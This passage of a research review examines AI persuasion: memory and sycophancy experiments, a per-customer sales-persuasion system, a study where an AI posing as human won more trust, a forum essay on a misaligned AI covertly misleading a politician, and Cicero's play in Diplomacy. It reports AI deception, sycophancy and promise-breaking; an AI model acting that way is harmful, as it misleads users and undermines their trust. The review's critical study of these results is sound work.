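Jain and colleagues asked their students to use a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini for whatever they normally asked an AI. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, with and without these conversations as context. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and the forum had decided in all ten cases that the person had. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the person had done something wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority view of three human raters on about 82% of a sample.

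The first column of figures gives the share of replies that were sycophantic when the model had no conversation history. The other columns give the estimated change, in percentage points, when the model could read the student's full conversations or a short profile based on them.

| Model | No history | Full conversations | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
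| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Gemini sided with the user in about 30% of cases without a profile and roughly 75% with one. The profile had far more effect than the conversations it came from, even though it contained less information. When the researchers gave the model the profile, they also told it to personalise its answer, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts in the profile.

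Some of the change did not depend on knowing the user. When the researchers replaced the student's history with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophantic replies still rose by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. A long stretch of helpful chat may make some models more agreeable, regardless of who the chat was with.

A larger experiment at Meta separates these explanations better. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. A different user's profile had little effect, so the models were evidently responding to the match between the profile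 and the person, not just to the presence of a profile.

The effect was smaller when the profile was further from the message. With 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions between the two, inappropriate agreement was 2.4 points higher than with no added text. Earlier conversation without any profile also increased inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even if the conversation had been with someone else.

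All 14 models agreed more when the profile matched, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Together with the result for GPT-5.1, this suggests that developers can largely prevent the problem. The users were invented, but that matters less here than it would in a study of persuasion, because the researchers measured the models' behavior, not the users' reactions. Real profiles may be vaguer or out of date, though, so the effect could be larger or smaller in everyday use.

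Memory also changed how models explained politics. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explain a possible government policy on subjects such as immigration and taxes. The students rated how close each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. When a model had correctly inferred a student's politics from the earlier chats, access to those chats moved its explanations closer to the student's views by roughly a quarter to half a point. Otherwise, access to the chats made no significant difference.

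### Following and leading

An assistant that agrees with people more can still influence them. Gabriel, an invented user, has quarrelled with his flatmate and is 60% sure he was in the right. If an assistant that knows nothing about him says he was partly to blame, his confidence falls to 40%. If an assistant that remembers months of his complaints about the flatmate takes his side, his confidence rises to 80%. Each assistant moves him by 20 points, but the first reverses his view and the second strengthens it.

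This kind of sycophancy could seriously harm someone with a dangerous belief, but it doesn't give the AI much control over what people believe. The same assistant would take the flatmate's side if the flatmate asked. If half of a country's users lean left and half lean right, sycophancy might make both halves more confident without changing the average opinion.

Agreement could still help someone who wants to influence others. Jain and colleagues mention research in which agreeable behaviour increased users' trust in models that were otherwise less friendly. An assistant might agree with someone about many small things and then recommend a particular mortgage. A company could also tell its AI what to argue for, as the researchers did in the contest with champion debaters. It is unclear whether memory would make an AI with such instructions more likely to give way to users or better at persuading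 them.

Neither experiment on sycophancy measured influence on people, because the students in the first never received the advice about the dilemmas and the users in the second were invented.

### Remembering too much

Hu and colleagues found other ways memory can make a conversation worse. *OP-Bench* contains 1,700 questions based on the histories of 20 users, and it tests whether an assistant uses personal information when it shouldn't. An assistant loses points for mentioning a user's hobby when answering an unrelated question, for agreeing with a false statement because it suits the user's profile, and for using the same few memories in every answer. Across six models and four memory systems, adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

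That range exaggerates the damage, because a model without memories can't mention them in the wrong place. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 without memory on questions unrelated to the user's interests, and almost any memory system would lower that. The results for false statements are more informative, since a model can agree with those whether or not it has memories. On false statements, adding memory lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 81 to around 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89 to around 60.

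The researchers traced part of the problem to how the systems search. The software returned stored notes even when none of them was relevant, and the models then gave the notes more than twice as much weight as the question, after an adjustment for length. Better recall did not prevent this, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show:

| Memory system | Recall of past conversations | Appropriate use of memory |
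|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 83 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 49 | 56 |
| Mem0 | 6 | 46 |
| MemU | 57 | 40 |
| MEMOS | 78 | 42 |

MEMOS recalled the most but used what it recalled less appropriately than ordinary retrieval did. Mem0 scored so low on recall that it may not have been working properly in this test, but it also made the assistant worse. Such mistakes could make a persuader less effective, because customers who hear about their dog every time they ask about their insurance will soon notice that information about them is being stored.

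### Learning what works on one customer

Most memory systems store what a person said, but a persuader would also like to know what has worked on that person before. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to record this, using car insurance as the example because customers renew every year.

MERIT keeps four kinds of memory about each customer. The first is a summary of each past conversation, including whether it ended in a sale. The second is a running estimate of the customer's state of mind, including trust and sensitivity to price. The third is a score for each persuasion strategy, such as logical argument or emotional appeal, which rises when the customer seems to be getting closer to a decision. The fourth is a record of the discounts the customer asked for and what the company offered.

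The system updates its estimate of trust gradually, so that one bad conversation doesn't erase years of good ones:

new trust = g × old trust + (1 − g) × latest signal,

where *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the estimate changes. If *g* is 0.8, old trust is 0.5 and the customer now seems completely trusting (1.0), the new estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6.

MERIT also builds a library of successful replies. It goes through the first 80% of a customer's conversations and writes three possible replies at each point. A second model, GPT-5, picks the most persuasive and explains why it should work on this customer. In a new conversation, MERIT looks up the eight explanations that best fit the current situation and adds them to the instructions of the model that writes the reply. That model never changes, so a company could use the method with any chatbot.

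An AI judge rated the persuasive appeal of replies from MERIT, which remembers what has worked on a customer, at 4.10 out of 5 when a small model wrote them, compared with 3.25 for the same model without memory. With GLM-5.1, a much larger model, the scores were 4.74 and 3.52. A competing system that mainly keeps summaries of past conversations scored 4.68 with GLM-5.1, so on a strong model, remembering what had worked added almost nothing to the benefit of the summaries.

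When the researchers removed any one of the four memories or the library, the small model's score fell to between 2.2 and 2.6, well below the 3.25 it had achieved with no memory at all. This is also hard to explain if the scores measure persuasion, because a salesman who has lost his notes on past discounts should still do better than one who has never met the customer. The missing part may have disrupted the instructions, or the judge's ratings may depend on features of the text that have little to do with persuasion.

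The larger problem is that the customers were invented. Kirti and colleagues combined seven types of customer, five personality traits and three income levels, and chose 60 of the resulting characters. Language models generated most of each character's ten years of conversations, which included events such as an accident or a lost job. People wrote some of the customers' lines and checked the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the customers' other replies, helped choose the strategies used on them, and later scored how persuasive MERIT was. MERIT may therefore have learned to persuade cautious, low-income customers as Gemini portrays them. If that portrayal is inaccurate, the error will affect both the customers' replies and the scores, and MERIT will get a high score for exploiting it.

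Invented customers are also unusually consistent. Apart from the effects of life events, the same written description guides a character's replies each year, so a strategy that worked on the character last year will tend to work again. Real customers have to pay if they say yes, and they can get tired of a sales technique, hear about a cheaper insurer from a colleague, or delete the renewal email. They can also find it creepy that the company remembers what they said years ago.

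Three human raters also compared conversations. In 51 of 75 cases, they thought MERIT made more progress towards a sale than the summary-based system did with the same small model. They preferred the summary-based system in 15 cases and rated the rest as ties. This is some evidence that the result doesn't just reflect the judge's unusual preferences. But the raters were reading someone else's conversation, and people are poor at telling which messages change minds. *MERIT* shows that a company can build a memory of what works on each customer without special training, but it is weak evidence that the memory would sell more insurance.

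### What a test of memory would need

A test of whether memory makes an AI more persuasive has to vary the memory and keep everything else the same. Comparing an assistant that has known someone for a year with a new one isn't enough, because the person also knows the old assistant and may have come to trust it. A good experiment could work like this:

1. Every participant has several conversations with the same AI over a few weeks, about ordinary matters such as work, money and family.
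2. In a final conversation, the AI argues for a policy or asks for a donation. The researchers randomly assign participants to four groups. In the first, the AI can read the participant's history and refer to it openly. In the second, it can read the history but must not mention it. In the third, it gets unrelated text of the same length, and in the fourth, it gets nothing.
3. The AI writes replies of similar length in all four groups, because longer replies could be more persuasive whatever the AI remembers.
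4. The researchers measure attitudes before and after the final conversation, along with any donation, and measure attitudes again some months later. A further group has a neutral final conversation as an active control.

Comparing the second and third groups would show how much the information itself helps the AI persuade people. Comparing the first and second would show whether people respond well or badly to being visibly remembered. To find out whether memory increases the AI's lead over humans, researchers could add human persuaders and give half of them notes on the earlier conversations. Good notes might help a human as much as memory helps the AI.

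The experiment would have to be big if the effect is small. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

people needed in each group = 16 × (s / d)²,

where *d* is the effect the researchers want to detect and *s* is the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of how much they vary. This gives about an 80% chance of finding a real effect of that size. Suppose *s* is 20 points. If a long history adds 3 points to the AI's persuasiveness, the researchers need about 710 people in each group. If it adds only 0.43 points, as the personal details did in the earlier experiments on British politics, they need about 35,000.

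A university could probably afford the smaller version. An AI company that already stores its users' conversations could run the larger one by asking for volunteers and switching the memory off for a random half of them. It wouldn't need to wait weeks for a history to build up.

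## Trust built over days and weeks

Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the effect of one persuasive conversation fades within months. But a partner who talks to someone every day can keep renewing it. Regular contact may also build trust, and a person who trusts the AI may need less persuading the next time. Experiments lasting a week or a month have measured this trust, but they provide less evidence about what an AI can do with it.

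### A week with two strangers

In romance scams, criminals befriend people online for weeks before defrauding them. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) examines whether AI could replace the workers who do the befriending, who are often trafficking victims themselves.

In their experiment, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person from the lead researcher's university who had received six hours of training. The other was an AI agent, running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that posed as a human. Both tried to build a friendly, non-romantic relationship, and the participants did not know until afterwards that one partner was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. Participants also filled in questionnaires about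 how much they trusted each partner.

Participants trusted the AI more overall than they trusted the human partners (p = 0.007). If they trusted both equally, chance would produce a difference this large in about 7 of 1,000 such studies. The AI also scored higher on emotional trust and on how connected participants felt. It scored higher on reliability and on a scale of trust in online settings too, but those differences could have been due to chance. The AI got 46% of participants (about 10 people) to install its app, and the human partners got 18% (about 4 people).

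A sample of 22 is small, but each participant rated both partners, so the comparison isn't skewed by some people being more trusting than others. The questionnaires are therefore fairly good evidence that these participants trusted this AI more than these humans. They might have trusted a different set of human partners more.

The evidence from the apps is weaker. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant without reporting a test. A suitable test would compare the number of people who installed only the AI's app with the number who installed only the human's. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, the split is 6 to 0, and chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If one of the four did not install the AI's app, the split is 7 to 1 and the probability rises to 7%, above the usual threshold of 5%. The AI also recommended a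 productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself.

Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, mostly for lack of time or interest. Everyone who left gave up both partners, so this needn't have favoured the AI, but those who stayed may have been unusually fond of chatting. The human partners also had far less practice than real scammers. Installing an app is a small request, and the experiment doesn't show that an AI would be better at asking for money. According to the 145 insiders the researchers interviewed, criminal groups leave that final request to experienced humans.

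The AI's lead may have come largely from giving people more attention. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one described it as a very good listener who made them feel "heard and understood". But people write more to someone they already like, so the extra messages could be a result of trust as well as a cause of it. The AI evidently didn't need near-perfect recall. It had summaries of earlier days but sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and participants accepted its apologies.

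After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so participants must have noticed real differences between the two partners, yet they had trusted the AI more. Gressel and colleagues attribute the correct answers to hindsight, because few participants had seriously doubted the AI during the week. But hindsight can make people think they knew all along without helping them identify the right partner.

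### A month with a warm or cold AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The participants knew it was an AI. There were no human partners, so the study compares different versions of an AI, not AI with people.

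The researchers varied how much the chatbot, Llama 3.1 70B, tried to form a relationship. A warm version joked, expressed feelings and took an interest in the user, while a cold version was formal and impersonal. They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a trait inside the model. While the model was processing text, they changed its internal activity to

new activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector,

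where λ was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Positive values made the chatbot warmer and negative values made it colder. The researchers assigned one of these values to each participant at random. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional lives or British politics, and gave half of them a chatbot with memory of earlier conversations.

The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

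| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Fell from about 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | No significant difference | Stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when the week's chats ended | +6.0 | Grew |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Believing that AI systems are conscious | +4.9 | No effect after a single conversation |

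People found the warm versions less engaging over time, even as their attachment to them grew. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, which narrowed the gap between them. Attachment was highest at λ = 0.5 and lower at the warmer setting of λ = 1, where the chatbot may have seemed overfamiliar.

Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern with dependence, in which people want something more while enjoying it less. They found the pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated that one extra person would show it for every 23 who used a warm AI instead of a cold one. The estimate was one extra person for every 11 when they compared people who discussed their emotions with a warm AI to people who discussed politics with a cold one.

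"Dependence" may be too strong a word. The researchers measured wanting by how sad people felt that the week's conversations had finished, and most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. People can be sad when a holiday ends without being dependent on holidays. Given the option, 44% of participants also spent extra time saying goodbye to the AI. In a separate study of people who had only one conversation, the odds of saying goodbye were half as high, which implies that about 28% did. This suggests that attachment grew over the month, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

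The month of conversation did not make people healthier or happier. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on emotional health, with no clear difference in loneliness or social connection. Right after a conversation, warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

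Memory had little effect on how much people liked the chatbot or on their wellbeing, although they noticed it. On a 100-point scale of how much the chatbot seemed to remember them, the version with memory scored 84 and the version without it 33. Memory raised ratings of the chatbot as a friend by 3 points, compared with 14.5 for warmth. Warm versions also seemed more personalised even without memory, so a friendly manner may partly substitute for it.

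Attachment differs from influence, and the closest measure of influence here was reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the AI and using its information or acting on its advice. Warmth increased reliance by 2.7 points, and discussing emotions instead of politics increased it by 8.6. The gap between the two topics grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas and donations with the chatbot each week, but the researchers left the effects on people's opinions and donations for a separate paper. Those results would be much better evidence on whether a month of friendship makes people easier to persuade.

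### Does it matter whether people know?

Participants in the week-long experiment trusted an AI they thought was human, while those in the month-long experiment grew attached to a partner they knew was an AI. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports on research that varied what people believed about their partner. The 492 participants, all German students, spent about 15 minutes on an online exercise designed to make strangers feel close. Each student and a supposed partner answered the same questions and read each other's answers. Some pairs made small talk, while others discussed subjects such as their most treasured memory.

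The partner's answers had actually been written weeks earlier. Six students wrote one set, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, wrote the other as six fictional students. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, each showing more overlap than the last.

When participants believed their partner was human, the AI's answers produced more closeness than human answers in the deeper conversations, with average scores of 4.48 and 3.85. In small talk, the human answers scored higher, but that difference could have been due to chance.

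The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that opening up to a stranger is risky for humans, because the stranger may be indifferent or use what they say against them, while a fictional student faces neither risk. However, the correlation was weak, and the researchers did not vary this language separately from the rest of the answers.

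The AI's lead can't come from remembering participants or predicting them individually, because PaLM 2 wrote its answers before they arrived. It also couldn't adapt to them or answer faster than a human.

In the second part of the study, which used only the deeper questions, the researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI. This lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, and these participants wrote about 8% less. They still felt closer to their partner at the end than at the start. The published averages imply that closeness in this group was about 3.7 whether an AI or a human had really written the answers, so the AI's lead almost disappeared.

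The paper's full title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. For it to hold, the label would have to change the size of the AI's lead, and the researchers tested this and found no significant effect (p = 0.155). Labelling answers as AI clearly reduced closeness overall, but the fact that it appeared to hurt the AI's answers more than the human ones could be due to chance.

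Feeling close to someone is also different from trusting them with money. Kleinert and colleagues planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could send money to their partner. They dropped the measure because 47% sent the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups.

Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* reports that the researchers want rules to ensure transparency. The evidence suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI would help somewhat because it reduces closeness, but Kirk and colleagues' participants became attached to a chatbot without any deception. Disclosure may also do less to prevent persuasion than to prevent friendship. In Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment, telling people that the chatbot was an AI did not affect how much it changed their opinions.

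A disclosure rule also depends on the operator's honesty. Gressel and colleagues told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human and then asked them in several ways whether they were AI. The models denied it in all 300 trials. Companies could train newer models to admit it, but criminals could still modify open models to deny it.

### Influence through good advice

People may also come to rely on an AI without feeling close to it, because its advice is usually good. The online forum essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that this reliance would give an AI more influence than any sales technique. The essay concerns future systems that are better than humans at every job that can be done remotely, and assumes that such a system wants people to believe certain false things.

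The main example is a busy politician whose AI tells her that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. She once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which cost her state $40 million, and she has since learned to listen. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent, and a think tank's report criticises his record. When she asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives her the weakest arguments available. The report also came from an AI, as did some of the angry letters from voters. The AI has been right about many surprising things, and she has no particular reason to doubt this claim more than those.

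Most of the AI's influence in this example comes from having been right before. It could mislead her without telling an outright lie, by choosing which facts to show her. According to the essay, distrust would also put politicians at a disadvantage, because those who check everything will be slower than rivals who don't.

A simple calculation shows why a good record reduces checking. Suppose that checking always reveals bad advice. It is then worth the trouble if

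chance that the advice is bad × loss from following it > cost of checking.

Suppose a check costs £50 and bad advice would cost £2,000. If an adviser is wrong 5% of the time, the expected loss is £100, and people should check. If the adviser is wrong only 1% of the time, the expected loss is £20, and checking is a waste of money. A more reliable adviser therefore has more opportunity to slip in an occasional falsehood. But people should still check a reliable adviser when the stakes are high enough. If bad advice would cost £1 million, even a 1% chance of error justifies spending up to £10,000 on a check.

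The politician is vulnerable mainly because her checks also depend on the AI. If she can telephone the adviser or ask someone who doesn't use the system, its good record is much less dangerous. The argument is therefore strongest where an AI both gives advice and controls most of the information people could use to test that advice.

Some evidence suggests that people act on AI advice, though it doesn't show that they do so blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, cites research in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to a comment on the forum essay, British police who banned Israeli fans from a football match cited an earlier visit by the fans' team that an AI had invented. If this is true, the police relied on AI output that wasn't meant to persuade them.

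Another commenter objects that human advisers already pose this problem. Technical experts often have political biases or exaggerate the dangers in their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much. This has caused trouble but has not destroyed any democracies. The commenter expects AI advisers to be similar unless events become so hard to follow that leaders have to defer to AI on nearly everything. Developers also constrain what their models say, and would probably be especially careful on the most important subjects, such as whether AI systems are dangerous.

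The essay's author replies that a human adviser influences only a few people, who still do most of their own thinking. An AI could advise many politicians at once, summarise their documents and decide which messages they see. The commenter accepts that people would be tempted to defer to such a system but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong word for it. The choice of word matters little under the broad definition of influence, but it affects what researchers should measure, because a test of how well an AI argues could miss this danger.

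The number of people using the same adviser seems the most important difference. Suppose ten ministers vote on a policy, and each has a different adviser, who has a 5% chance of misleading them. If the advisers' errors are independent, the chance that at least six ministers are misled is about 3 in a million. If all ten get the same advice from one AI that is equally likely to mislead them, the chance is 5%. Human advisers' errors are not independent, since many advisers attended the same universities and read the same newspapers, so the true gap is smaller. But the gap is still a good reason not to assume that a government can cope with a biased AI just because it copes with biased experts.

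The essay proposes that AI systems with conflicting goals check one another, and that the copies of an AI in government not all share one large memory. Checking would fail if the systems cooperated or could not see each other's work. Developers' constraints help only if training works reliably, which the essay assumes it may not, and they also give developers some control over the advice.

This kind of influence depends on prediction, but mainly of events, such as what will happen if a bill fails, rather than of the listener's reactions. It also takes time to build. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, the AI argued for the wrong answer about half the time, and people followed it less as the quiz went on. A fair test of the essay's argument would give people months of good advice from an AI, then one bad but harmless recommendation, and compare how many followed it with how many followed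 the same recommendation from a trusted human.

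## Cicero and human players in the game of Diplomacy

Researchers who study persuasion can measure whether someone changed their mind, but they rarely know what the persuader expected. In the board game Diplomacy, they can record a player's forecasts, messages and moves separately, and then see who wins.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the forces of a European power shortly before the First World War. They compete for marked places on the map called supply centres, and a player who controls more than half of them wins. Each turn, players first talk privately in pairs, then all give orders to their armies and fleets at the same time. The rules don't oblige anyone to keep a promise. But players usually need each other's help, because a lone unit is usually too weak to take a defended place and one player's unit can support another's attack. A player therefore has to gain the trust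 of rivals.

### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Meta's program Cicero combines a language model with a planner. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. They trained it on records of 125,261 online games, of which 40,408 included the players' messages. There were almost 13 million messages in all.

1. It predicted every player's moves. A model that imitates human players made a first forecast from the board and from Cicero's own conversations, and the planner then adjusted the forecast for each player's self-interest.
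2. It chose the move that would do best against those predictions, with a small penalty for moves that a human would be unlikely to make.
3. It turned the plan into an intention, a pair of moves for itself and the player it was writing to. Its own half was the move it really planned to make. For the other half, it considered moves that would benefit the recipient or that the recipient was likely to make anyway, and picked the one most useful to itself.
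4. The language model wrote messages to fit the intention.
5. Several filters removed bad messages.

Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version.

The adjustment for self-interest uses the formula

adjusted probability of a move ∝ imitation probability × e^(value of the move / λ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and λ sets how closely the forecast follows human habits. Suppose Italy has promised not to attack Austria, and people in Italy's position keep such promises 80% of the time. The odds of an attack are then 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. If attacking is worth 0.1 more to Italy than keeping the promise and λ is 0.1, the odds rise to 0.25 × e¹ = 0.68, which is a probability of 40%. If λ is 1, the probability rises only to 22%. The program repeats the calculation many times, because the value of each player's move depends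 on what the others do. Cicero didn't try to detect lies as such during play. It gave less weight to promises that a player would gain from breaking.

Staying close to human play matters because Diplomacy requires cooperation. A program that trains by playing against itself can become unbeatable at a two-player game like chess, but in Diplomacy it can develop habits that work only with its own copies. Earlier versions did badly with human allies.

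One group of filters caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a test, and another caught 65% of messages that contradicted Cicero's plan. One filter recalculated what everyone would do after reading a draft, and rejected the draft if it would make the plan less successful. This is a limited form of causal prediction. Cicero used it mainly to avoid giving away its plans, whereas the reward model in the experiments on British politics picked the most persuasive of many drafts. Cicero also considered only how its messages would affect the current turn, so it didn't predict how a favour or an insult would change a relationship later in the game.

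Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for the humans. Seven equally good players would average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game, and second, behind one person, among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won a tournament with 21 participants.

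Some press coverage credited Cicero with a talent for negotiation and trickery. Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of successful negotiation from a test game against one of the researchers. Cicero, playing France, refused to give Tunis to Turkey. It suggested Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead and explained how, and Turkey agreed. But we can't tell from the league results how often this happened or how much it contributed to Cicero's score, because Cicero sent its usual messages in every league game. Cicero may also have benefited from the five-minute negotiation periods, because it could write quickly to six people.

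### Counting promises, lies and persuasion

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues organised 24 new games to measure Cicero's communication separately. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats, 99 of the 168 in total. The human players knew some of their opponents were bots. They had ten minutes to negotiate each turn.

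Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they planned to make, and the researchers recorded Cicero's plans as well. They also trained a program to extract the moves players discussed in new messages, using thousands of messages from older games in which annotators had marked the moves mentioned. The researchers could then compare plans, messages and final orders.

The researchers counted persuasion as successful if one player suggested a move that the other had not planned and the other then made it. They counted a commitment as broken if a player promised or agreed to make a move and didn't. Suppose Germany plans to enter the North Sea and England suggests Sweden instead. England has persuaded Germany if Germany goes to Sweden, and Germany has broken a commitment if it agrees to go there but attacks Norway.

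A player who breaks a commitment may have made it honestly and then changed plans, so the researchers also asked people to mark which messages they sent were lies and which messages they received they suspected were lies.

Humans and Cicero both attempted persuasion in around 8% of their messages. The table shows how often they succeeded.

| Sender | Success in persuading humans | Success in persuading Cicero |
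|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's move, but Cicero wrote more, with about 205 messages per seat in each game compared with 107 for humans. Applying the 8% to the number of messages people received gives roughly 60 successful attempts by Cicero and 40 by humans, or about 0.6 per seat in each game for both. Humans had fewer people to persuade, since they couldn't persuade themselves, but Cicero's greater number of messages made up for much of its lower success rate.

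The difference in success rates may also reflect distrust of machines. People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. Yet Cicero seems to have been more reliable. It broke commitments to humans in 0.76% of its messages to them, compared with 1.5% for messages between humans. People admitted to lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero and 2% of their messages to one another. (The paper gives 3.7% and 0.6%, because it divides both counts by all the messages humans sent.) People were poor at identifying lies. Of the 162 messages from other people that they marked as lies, only five were among the 45 that the senders had marked as lies.

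Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify Cicero once they know that bots may be playing, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. By the end of a game, players' guesses had an average F-score of 0.81 out of 1. This score combines the share of bots they found with how often they were right when they called someone a bot. But about two thirds of each person's opponents were bots. If the score measures how well players detected bots, someone who called every opponent a bot would have scored about 0.8.

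The measures of persuasion and promises have errors too. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 81% of the cases the program classified as persuasion were correct, but only 51% of those it classified as broken commitments were. The program also looked back only one message, so it could miss persuasion that took a long conversation. It recognised specific moves but not alliances, which skilled human players rely on. A player who says "let's work together against Austria" may influence the whole game without suggesting a move. The comparison may therefore underestimate human influence in particular.

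### Winning without changing anyone's plans

A copy of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Copies held 59% of the seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. Whichever country it played, Cicero also ended with more supply centres on average than humans did. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 to 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 to 3.9). Cicero was much better at winning than the people it played against, even though its attempts to persuade them succeeded less often than attempts by humans did.

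In a social game like Diplomacy, a player can benefit from predicting other people's decisions without influencing them. For example, if an Austrian player foresees that Turkey is about to leave Bulgaria undefended, Austria can take Bulgaria without having talked to Turkey or affected its decision.

Cicero also seems to have been hard to influence. Human attempts at persuasion succeeded 8.6% of the time against Cicero and 21.1% against other people. This may be because Cicero's planner rejects proposals that would leave it worse off, however friendly the message.

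Wongkamjan and colleagues tested more directly how much messages help, in 180 games between copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent ordinary messages, messages only about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies sending the best kind of message gained only 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random ones (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), whereas playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

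But copies of Cicero already predict each other well, so they may have little to communicate. People might turn on a player who sent them random messages. The researchers planned further games against humans in which Cicero could send little except information about moves. Without those games, the evidence that Cicero beats people mainly through strategy is good but indirect.

Talk can also help without changing anyone's plans. If an ally is considering an attack and a friendly message prevents it, the ally keeps the original plan and the program records no persuasion. Some of what looks like pure strategy may depend on Cicero's friendliness having kept other players from attacking.

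It is also unclear how much of Cicero's strategic advantage comes from predicting people. To choose a good move, a player has to predict what others will do and work out the best response. Neither paper compares the accuracy of Cicero's predictions with that of human players, so Cicero might predict people no better than an experienced player does and win because it is better at working out responses.

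Cicero's weakness at persuasion is little evidence of how well current systems persuade, because its language model was very small by today's standards. It had 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The AI systems that beat champion debaters in 2026 were far more capable writers. A current model with Cicero's planner might play and persuade better than Cicero did.

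### Language models playing one another

Later work on Diplomacy has mostly tested AI systems against other AI systems. *DipLLM* (2025) compares a language model trained for the game with Cicero, but the players could not exchange messages, so the results are only about planning.

Early in 2025, general-purpose models could barely play Diplomacy. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), only three models, o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o, could finish a simplified version with a single player. A few months later, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) got much smaller models to play complete games with negotiation without extra training, mainly by describing the board more clearly. Each model they ranked played France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score.

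Duffy and colleagues found that without negotiation, o3 beat the next-best model, Kimi K2, by 3.1 points on their scale. With negotiation, its lead was only 0.65 points. They suggest that o3 formed alliances and then held back from taking its allies' territory, which would mean that a skilled negotiator can also be influenced by its own alliances. But the change in the lead is small enough to be chance.

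In Diplomacy games, four models broke their promises at rates ranging from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a share of all messages, not of promises. Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, since the models most often failed to keep promises to attack or to support another player's unit, and they often gave invalid support orders.

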